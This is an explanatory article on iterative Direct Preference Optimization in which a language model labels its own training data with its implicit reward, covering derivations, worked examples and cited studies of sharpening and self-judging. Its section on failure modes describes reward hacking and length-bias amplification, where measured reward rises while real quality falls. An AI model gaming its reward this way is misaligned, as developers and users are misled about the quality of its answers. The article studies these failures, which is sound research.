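# What goes wrong when a language model's own implicit reward labels its training data

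## How can a language model end up labelling its own training data?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, including every possible answer to a prompt. A chatbot draws its reply from that distribution. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training usually comes next, using comparisons that record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a common method for this stage. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Alibaba used it for Qwen2, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

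A model trained with DPO also defines a score for any answer, called its implicit reward, so no separate scoring model is needed. Some training pipelines use this score to decide which of the model's own new answers are better, then train the model on those decisions. The model therefore learns from its own labels, and a mistake in them can become a mistake in the model, which then produces the next labels.

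### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. To train on them, most methods assume that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

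$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. DPO depends on the fact that adding the same number to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged.

RLHF estimates the hidden reward with an explicit reward model. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the result until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. Then they train the language model itself, now called the policy, to give answers that score well. They also charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

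$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time.

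### Deriving DPO

DPO pursues the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

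Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's answers by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt and the reference model, but not on the policy or the answer. The quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $\log Z(x)$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in closed form.

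Nobody can use that formula directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both of them, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human preference, expressed entirely through two language models whose probabilities are easy to compute. Putting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the observed labels yields the DPO loss. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference model's,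 it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This has exactly the form of the loss for an explicit reward model, with one substitution. Where the reward model's score used to stand, there is now

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$$

which is the implicit reward. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it gives most weight to the pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order.

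### What the implicit reward measures

Computing an implicit reward takes one pass of the answer through the policy and one through the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's and multiplying the result by $\beta$ gives the reward, which is positive for answers that training has made more likely.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a true reward of 0.1 and B with a true reward of 0. The reference model gives A 20% and B 80%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies A's weight by $e \approx 2.72$, which after normalising puts A at about 40% and B at 60%. The implicit rewards are then roughly 0.07 for A and −0.03 for B. Both are about 0.03 below the true rewards, so the difference between them is still 0.1. That shift of 0.03 is $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it varies from prompt to prompt, so implicit rewards can rank answers to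 the same prompt but cannot show that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. The ranking can also differ from a ranking by probability, since A has the higher implicit reward here even though B is still more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form, so DPO can in principle express the same preferences as any of those reward functions. The formula also gives a score for any pair of language models, even if neither has learned anything about quality. Training on preference pairs gives a reason to trust the score, although a finite dataset never brings the policy exactly to $\pi^*$. Still, anyone who keeps a DPO-trained model together with its reference model has a working scorer without further training. In their closing discussion, Rafailov and colleagues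 ask whether "self-labeling from the DPO policy" could make use of unlabelled prompts.

### One round of iterative DPO

In its original form, DPO is an offline method that uses preference pairs fixed before training starts. As training proceeds, the policy's answers drift away from those in the dataset, so the pairs end up comparing answers the policy would no longer write. Iterative DPO addresses this by collecting new pairs in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt. A judge of some kind scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Training on these pairs with DPO produces the policy for the next round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained for 300 steps on 9,600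 pairs in each round.

The designer also has to choose a reference model for each round. Some pipelines keep the original one throughout. Others, including Chen and colleagues' pipeline, replace it with the latest policy every round.

Fresh answers from the current policy are called on-policy data, and there is good evidence that they help. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with a close relative of DPO on four datasets, changing only where the answers came from. At an equal KL distance from the starting model, training on fresh answers generally gave better policies than training on a fixed dataset. The judge that labelled the fresh answers had learned from the same preference data, so the advantage did not come from additional human judgements. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations,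 such as wider coverage in the fresh data or poor answers in the fixed data, and found none convincing on its own. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own output. The policies trained offline were better than those trained on fresh answers at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones, which matters for any loop in which one model both writes and judges.

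Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of sampling from the policy depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the best answers. If it rarely produces them, sampling from the policy gradually shifts probability towards them. Offline training can do well enough if they are already likely.

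Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give a more recent theoretical account in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. It centres on coverage, which is how well the sampled answers represent the variation among the answers the ideal policy would give. Each round brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch has better coverage and is more informative. They prove that, in a simplified setting with large enough batches, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $C$ measures how badly the starting model covers the target, an offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs far fewer when $C$ is large, because the part of its comparison count that depends on $C$ grows only like $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

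The proof assumes a labeller that reports the true preferences exactly. With any other labeller, as Kim and colleagues point out, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. Fresh answers only make it converge faster.

Training a model on its own fresh answers does not always improve it faster than training on static ones. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization …?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using the same outside reward model, PairRM, to label both. In the first round, fresh answers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct about three times the improvement that static ones did. They gave the weaker Zephyr-7B about 0.4 times as much, and the small Phi-2 model got slightly worse. After one round on static data, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 percentage points in win rate from its own answers, compared with 3.0 from more static data. Sun and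 colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse data early on and high-quality data later. One plausible explanation is that a weak model's samples contain too few good answers for a judge to find.

### Where the labels come from

Each round of training produces new, unlabelled answers. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), methods that consult a human annotator or a reward model throughout training can require far more computing and annotation. Human labelling in every round is slow and expensive, so most pipelines automate it in one of three ways.

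The most conventional choice is a fixed external judge, such as a reward model like PairRM, a stronger language model, or a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. The judge applies the same standard in every round, but it can become less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy may move towards kinds of answers on which the judge was never accurate.

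An outside judge can change along with the policy. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model in every round on the policy's latest mathematical solutions. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, had annotated those solutions, so the reward model's information about quality still came from outside the policy.

A prompted self-judge is the policy itself, instructed to score or compare its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their judging prompt awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times, and the average scores determined which answers formed the training pair. Training the policy also changes the judge, and Yuan and colleagues hoped that judging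 would improve along with answering. The judging prompt, the seed data and the separate model that wrote new prompts stayed the same.

Yuan and colleagues' loop relied partly on outside judgments. The seed data included 1,630 examples of judging, which they had selected because the scores agreed with human rankings. They also used comparisons by another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

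The remaining source is the implicit reward, which requires no judging prompt and no written verdict. Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated, and they call their method DICE. In round $t$ the score of an answer is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy and $\pi_{t-2}$ the one before it. (DICE also subtracts a penalty for length.) Both halves of the fraction move in every round, and only the formula stays put. In the first round the score compares the DPO-trained model with its predecessor, so it reflects what the model learned from GPT-4's labels. In the second it compares the output of round one with the model that entered round one. The yardstick is then the most recent change in the policy, and that change came at least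 partly from the model's own labels.

| Source of labels | What changes between rounds | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed external judge | The policy and its answers | The judge |
| Prompted self-judge | The policy, its answers and therefore the judge | The judging prompt and any seed data |
| Implicit reward | The policy, its answers and, in DICE, the reference model inside the score | The formula and any original preference data kept for reuse |

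A self-labelling loop repeats training with labels from either of the last two sources. Here too, the line between self-labelling and outside feedback is not completely strict. Chen and colleagues describe DICE as working without external feedback, and no outside judge labels its new answers, but they chose $\beta$ using scores from a benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo grades.

### Names for what can go wrong

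Bias amplification occurs when a preference for some feature, such as length, grows over rounds beyond what that feature contributes to quality. The first round of DICE shows how this can begin. Without the length penalty, the answers that the implicit reward labelled as chosen were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. A policy trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers, and the next round of labelling starts from those.

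Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Tang and colleagues used a separate "golden" preference model to stand in for true quality in their experiments. As training moved the policies further from their starting point, their win rate according to that model rose and then fell. Using fresh answers raised the peak win rate but did not prevent the decline.

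People use "collapse" to mean that a model can no longer improve, or that it loses the ability to give varied, correct or fluent answers. Kim and colleagues describe a loss of variety caused by moving the reference model. If a pipeline optimises the same reward in every round and measures the penalty from the latest policy each time, the effects of the rounds multiply. After $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{K r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. As $K$ grows, all the probability concentrates on the single highest-scoring answer. In the toy case above, answer A would rise from 20% to 40% after one round, 65% after two and 97% after five. This happens even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the penalty from the original model, or subtracting from the reward what earlier rounds have already built in.

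An external anchor is information about answer quality that does not come from the current policy or its earlier versions. DICE uses the UltraFeedback pairs from the original DPO training as an anchor. GPT-4 labelled these pairs, and Chen and colleagues mix them with the self-labelled pairs in every round.

### How researchers keep score

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks that recur in this literature. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts that share for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding technical queries and also uses a language model as judge. Scores are hard to compare between papers because the judge varies. Chen and colleagues, for example, used Mistral Large to save money.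 Because language models do the scoring on both benchmarks, a higher score may partly reflect preferences that the judge shares with the model under test, and not only better answers.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. In its successor, RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing succeeds only 25% of the time.

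## What can a model learn from labels it produced itself?

With a few idealising assumptions, we can work out mathematically what happens when a model repeatedly trains on answers labelled by its own implicit reward. Under these assumptions, each round of training either repeats or enlarges a change the model has already made, or does nothing. Whether repeating the change helps depends on what the change was.

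### Solving the loop

The optimal policy under DPO's objective is proportional to the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In a self-labelling loop the reward $r$ is itself a comparison of two policies, so one formula can go inside the other.

For this to work exactly, the labels must preserve the size of the gap between two rewards. Soft labels do this because each one is the probability that one answer beats the other, which the Bradley-Terry model computes from the reward gap. DPO's loss on soft labels is lowest when the new policy's implicit reward has the same gaps as the reward that produced the labels, and the policy that achieves this is the one in the formula. The policy must also be "tabular", meaning that training can set the probability of every answer independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified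 Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the equivalence between rewards and policies for that case. In a neural network, each parameter affects many answers, so a real model follows the results below only roughly.

The loop has two reference models, and a designer can treat them differently. One is the denominator in the reward. The other is the model that the KL penalty measures distance from during training. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before preference training, $\pi_1$ the policy after ordinary DPO on outside labels, and $\pi_t$ the current policy.

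Suppose first that both references move every round, as they do in DICE. The reward is then $\beta \log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, the penalty starts from $\pi_t$, and $\beta$ cancels:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}, \qquad \log \pi_{t+1} - \log \pi_t = \log \pi_t - \log \pi_{t-1} + \text{constant}$$

The last change in log-probabilities simply repeats. If the previous round doubled the odds of one answer against another, this round doubles them again.

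Now let the training reference move while the reward keeps comparing the policy with $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}$$

Each self-labelled round doubles the total change in log-odds since $\pi_0$. If ordinary DPO first doubled the odds, they are four times their original value after one self-labelled round and 16 times after two.

With both references fixed at $\pi_0$, the formula gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0 \cdot \pi_t/\pi_0 = \pi_t$, and nothing changes. Chen and colleagues note this property of the implicit reward: the best policy for the reward is the policy that defined it. (Moving only the reference inside the reward would send the policy round a cycle that returns to its starting point every six rounds.)

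These results assume that labelling and training use the same $\beta$. If labelling uses half the training value, each change is half as large as the one before, and the total never exceeds twice the original change. If labelling uses twice the training value, the changes grow.

Repeating the first case $k$ times gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{(k+1)\hat r_1/\beta}$, where $\hat r_1$ is the model's implicit reward after ordinary DPO. A single round of training on $\hat r_1$ with a weaker penalty, $\beta/(k+1)$, would produce the same policy, so the extra rounds in this idealised loop only loosen the original penalty. The judge doesn't improve either, because the reward gaps between answers stay the same even though its two component models change every round.

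### A worked example

In a made-up example, a prompt has three possible answers. A is good (true quality 1), B is equally correct but padded (0.6), and C is wrong (0). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Ordinary DPO changes these to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, perhaps because the people who labelled the data disliked wrong answers but also preferred long ones.

The implicit reward now ranks B first, A second and C last. C is in the correct place, but A and B are in the wrong order. If both references move, each round multiplies the weights of A, B and C by 1, 1.25 and 0.5, respectively, and then normalises them.

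| Stage | A (good) | B (padded) | C (wrong) | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.640 |
| After ordinary DPO | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Self-labelled round 1 | 0.372 | 0.581 | 0.047 | 0.721 |
| Round 2 | 0.332 | 0.648 | 0.021 | 0.720 |
| Round 3 | 0.288 | 0.703 | 0.009 | 0.710 |
| Round 4 | 0.246 | 0.750 | 0.004 | 0.696 |
| Round 5 | 0.207 | 0.791 | 0.002 | 0.682 |

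The first self-labelled round raises quality because it takes probability away from the wrong answer, C. By the second round C has very little probability left to lose, but the padded answer, B, keeps gaining probability relative to the good one, so quality falls from then on. In round nine it drops below the original reference model's 0.640, and in the long run it approaches 0.6, the value of B alone.

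Nothing went wrong with the training here, and the judge applied the same ranking throughout. The ranking helped as long as there were wrong answers to remove. If ordinary DPO had moved the extra probability to A instead, giving 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the same loop would have raised mean quality from 0.740 to 0.805 in one round and to 0.915 in five. The loop cannot distinguish the two cases, because its only signal in both is that one answer has become more likely than before.

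The decline comes sooner if the reward's reference stays at $\pi_0$. Two self-labelled rounds then move the policy as far as three rounds do in the table, and three rounds move it as far as seven.

### Hard labels have no natural stopping point

DICE uses hard labels instead of soft ones. It records only that the top-scoring answer in a batch beat the bottom-scoring one, which treats the preference as certain. This makes a large difference in the example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward of B after ordinary DPO is only 0.022 above that of A, which corresponds to a 50.6% chance that B is better. The chance that B is better than C is 52.3%.

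DPO's loss on one hard-labelled pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.31 at 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and it keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is optimal. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) traces this lack of a finite optimum to the Bradley-Terry model. If one answer always beats another, Bradley-Terry can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero at any finite strength of the KL penalty.

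In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine how far the policy moves. The three-case solution therefore describes the direction the policy moves in a hard-labelled round better than the distance. The solution also explains how a loop can move a policy a long way based on very weak preferences.

When several people judge the same pair of answers, disagreement between them reveals that the answers are close. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* points out that real datasets often contain only one human judgement per pair. A developer could collect more, but the implicit reward gives a pair the same scores every time, so labelling it again doesn't help.

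One remedy is a loss with a finite target. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses a variant of one such loss, IPO, which is lowest when training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other by exactly $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 148. IPO stops the gap from growing forever, but its target is the same for pairs the judge could barely separate and pairs with an obvious winner.

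Picking the best and worst answers also changes which comparisons enter the training data. In the example, a batch with all three answers yields the correct label B over C, but a batch without C yields the wrong label B over A. DICE draws 16 samples, and C is missing from them 19% of the time when its probability is 0.10 and about 72% of the time when its probability is 0.02. So as the model gets better at avoiding wrong answers, a larger share of its labels compares A with B, the pair its judge gets wrong.

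### Why self-made labels add no evidence

There is a more general reason to expect limits. Human preferences influenced the original dataset, and the dataset influenced $\pi_1$. After that, an implicit-reward loop consults only the models it already has. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that no amount of further processing can increase the information about the original source. If $H$ stands for what people prefer, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then for every later round

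$$I(H; \pi_t) \le I(H; \pi_0, \pi_1)$$

New prompts may add information about what people ask, but not about which answers people would like. Random sampling produces text the model has never written before, but it doesn't add information about preferences either, because the randomness is unrelated to them.

Real pipelines rarely rely on the model's own labels alone. DICE also replays preference pairs, uses settings tuned on benchmarks, and penalizes length because its designers knew that longer answers are not automatically better. Some of the improvement from such a pipeline may come from these additions.

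The inequality limits information, but a model's performance can still improve without new information, because the model may contain knowledge that its typical answers don't reflect. Extrapolating, as in the exact solution above, is one way to use that knowledge. If the first round of DPO moved the policy in a good direction but the penalty stopped it early, moving further in that direction helps.

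A model can instead learn to concentrate probability on answers it already favours. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Its sampled answers are correct 51% of the time on average. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 70% without any new information about the questions. But the model then never gives the correct answer to the 30 questions it used to get right only some of the time.

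### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed this second possibility into a theory. They start from the same puzzle about the data-processing inequality and propose that self-improvement extracts "hidden knowledge", which the model has but cannot easily use because doing so takes too much computation. A language model can quickly calculate the probability of any given answer, but finding its most likely answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. They show that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

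Sharpening means training a model to put more probability on answers that score well under some reward computed from the model itself. For most of their theory, Huang and colleagues use the simplest such reward, the log-probability $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ of the answer under the starting model. With this reward the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

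Raising probabilities to a power greater than one makes large ones larger relative to small ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely answer.

Log-probability as a reward scores an answer by how likely it is, whereas the implicit reward scores it by how much more likely it has become during training. Their errors can also differ. Every extra word lowers an answer's log-probability, so sharpening tends to favour short answers, while the implicit reward in DICE favoured long ones without a length penalty.

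A sharpened model is useful once its most likely answer has a probability above one half. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step, is then certain to find that answer. If a complete answer has more than half of the total probability, each of its tokens must have more than half at its own position, so greedy decoding picks each one. Below one half, greedy decoding can pick a likely first token and miss the most likely complete answer.

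The number of samples needed to train a model towards its own most likely answers depends on how often the starting model already produces them. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads off their probabilities needs samples in proportion to one divided by the most likely answer's probability, averaged over prompts. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, the average is 1,000. Drawing many answers, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this lower limit. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can do better when the model has additional structure.

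Huang and colleagues explicitly assume, rather than prove, that the most likely answer is a good one, and they test this assumption separately. They drew up to 50 answers per question from several models, on tasks including school mathematics, logic and college science, and kept the answer with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model improved on at least one task. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they checked.

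Drawing more samples sometimes reduced accuracy instead of improving it. This happened with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because the model was too weak on the task for its probabilities to be a useful guide. It happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, because the selection favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

Training on the selected answers kept some of the benefit. On the harder MATH problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding from the original model. It rose by 12% on a logic task and by only 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, since Huang and colleagues trained only on combinations of model and task that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The figures also cover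 only one round of sharpening, so they provide little evidence about repeated rounds.

### When checking is easier than answering

Prompting a model to judge its own answers is based on a similar hope, that it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model answer each question 128 times and then judge its own answers. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers it approved minus the average quality of all its answers. Training on the approved answers should improve the model by about that much, as long as the training reproduces them faithfully.

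The definition applies to any judge, including an implicit reward. If the judge gives each answer a weight $w$ and the true quality is $u$, the gap on one prompt is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the averages run over the model's own answers. The gap is positive exactly when weight and quality go together among the answers the model currently gives. In the worked example the weights are always 1, 1.25 and 0.5, yet the gap is +0.021 in the first self-labelled round, −0.001 in the second and −0.010 in the third. A judge can therefore become harmful without changing at all, because the mistakes it was good at catching have disappeared.

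Song and colleagues found that, with the judge held constant, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable, because its errors were harder to detect. A more capable judge widened the gap. When the same model wrote and judged the answers, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every judging method, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. With reliable judging prompts, larger models captured a greater share of the improvement available to them.

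How much a model gains from judging its own attempts also depends on the task. In small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and judging its own attempts raised this by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too difficult for a particular model to check. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point for every model. Song and colleagues suggest that judging adds little there because a model has either learned a fact or hasn't.

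A newer paper, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), complicates that explanation. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could consistently recognise a fact before they could state it, but the gap usually closed with enough exposure. The researchers found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. A gap for facts does exist, but mainly for facts that a model has seen only a moderate number of times.

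A self-labelling loop may be unable to use facts that the model recognises but never states. The researchers supplied a correct answer for the model to accept and a wrong one for it to reject, but in a loop the model has to produce the correct answer itself before it can approve it. The models also continued to accept the old answer after training on a changed fact, even though they gave the new one, so a judge of this kind would have no basis for preferring the current answer.

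Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from what they call aesthetic gaps, where a model prefers writing that it could not have produced. Much of the preference training for chatbots concerns aesthetic quality. This is also the hardest kind of quality to verify, because it has no answer key, and evidence from mathematics or sudoku may not apply to it.

Even where a gap exists, training shrinks it. In the mathematics experiments of Song and colleagues, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Two of the models improved in the first round by more than their gap could account for, and the extra improvement came from learning to put the final answer in the format that the benchmark expected.

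### Guarantees about confidence

In early 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues published a more optimistic theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, with what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for iterative self-rewarding. They argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model and protect against collapse. If they are right about loops in general, the worries raised by the worked example would be much less serious.

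The theorems of Fu and colleagues apply when the reward is the policy's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and the training reference is updated to the latest policy each round. This is repeated sharpening. Fu and colleagues present it as a model of the self-rewarding approach that Yuan and colleagues introduced, but the log-probability reward differs from both the implicit reward and the written verdict of a prompted self-judge.

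They also define a policy as failing on a prompt if it gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half. The definition doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct or whether anyone would prefer it.

Two quantities describe how confident the policy is. The first, $\kappa_t$, is the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives its top answer in round $t$. It equals 1 when the policy is always certain and is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. The same quantity governs sampling in the theory of Huang and colleagues. The second, $c$, is the lowest probability the policy gives its top answer on any prompt in any round.

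Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what a single round can do. In the hardest cases, its failure rate is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training could produce. A diffuse starting model with too few samples is therefore likely to remain diffuse. Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ samples in each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it states that

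$$P\big(\text{top answer has probability} \le 1-\delta\big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}$$

$$S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad D_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\, q^{\,T-1}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and setting $\delta$ to one half gives the definition of failure above. The term $S$ remains no matter how many rounds are run, while $D_T$ contains the starting model's $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that a poor starting model soon stops mattering.

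The definition of $c$ undermines that reading because it covers every round, including round zero. The starting model's top answer therefore always has a probability of at least $c$, and $\kappa_0$ can't be greater than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays, so infinitely many rounds can at best halve the bound that applies after one round. If the starting model spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ answers, both terms are on the order of $\sqrt{M}$, and the poor start still affects the bound through $c$.

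The same problem affects the estimate of how many rounds are enough, which is proportional to $\log(c\,\kappa_0)$. Since $c\,\kappa_0$ is at most 1, the logarithm is zero or negative, so the formula never gives a positive number of rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that repeated sharpening rescues diffuse models, though it may well do so in practice.

The proofs show that, with enough samples and a clear enough favourite, the policy becomes confident, giving most of its probability to one answer. That answer is the original favourite whenever the rounds come close to their ideal result, because each exact round raises all the probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and leaves their order unchanged. The proof of the single-round limit measures success by the probability on the starting model's top answer.

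In the worked example, a policy can succeed by the definition of Fu and colleagues while its mean quality falls. After ordinary DPO, the policy gives B, the padded answer, a probability of exactly 0.50, which counts as a failure. One exact round of sharpening with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the probabilities to the eleventh power. B then has a probability of 0.92, which counts as a success, but mean quality drops from 0.700 to 0.632.

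A low $\kappa$ also does not prevent collapse onto one answer, since a policy that always gives the same wrong answer with complete certainty has the ideal value of 1. The bound only rules out a policy that becomes far too diffuse.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for rewards based on certainty to improve correctness. The starting model must already put a useful amount of probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the task. The survey adds that optimising confidence can weaken this correlation over time.

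*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the most common final answer among its own attempts. An exact update multiplies the weight of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. The paper proves that the policy converges on the answer that was most common at the start, whether right or wrong, provided that the majority answer doesn't switch and that each update increases its probability.

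Experiments on single problems are consistent with this. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Training corrected the model's greedy answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, correctness did not change, and the model became more confident in the answer it already favored.

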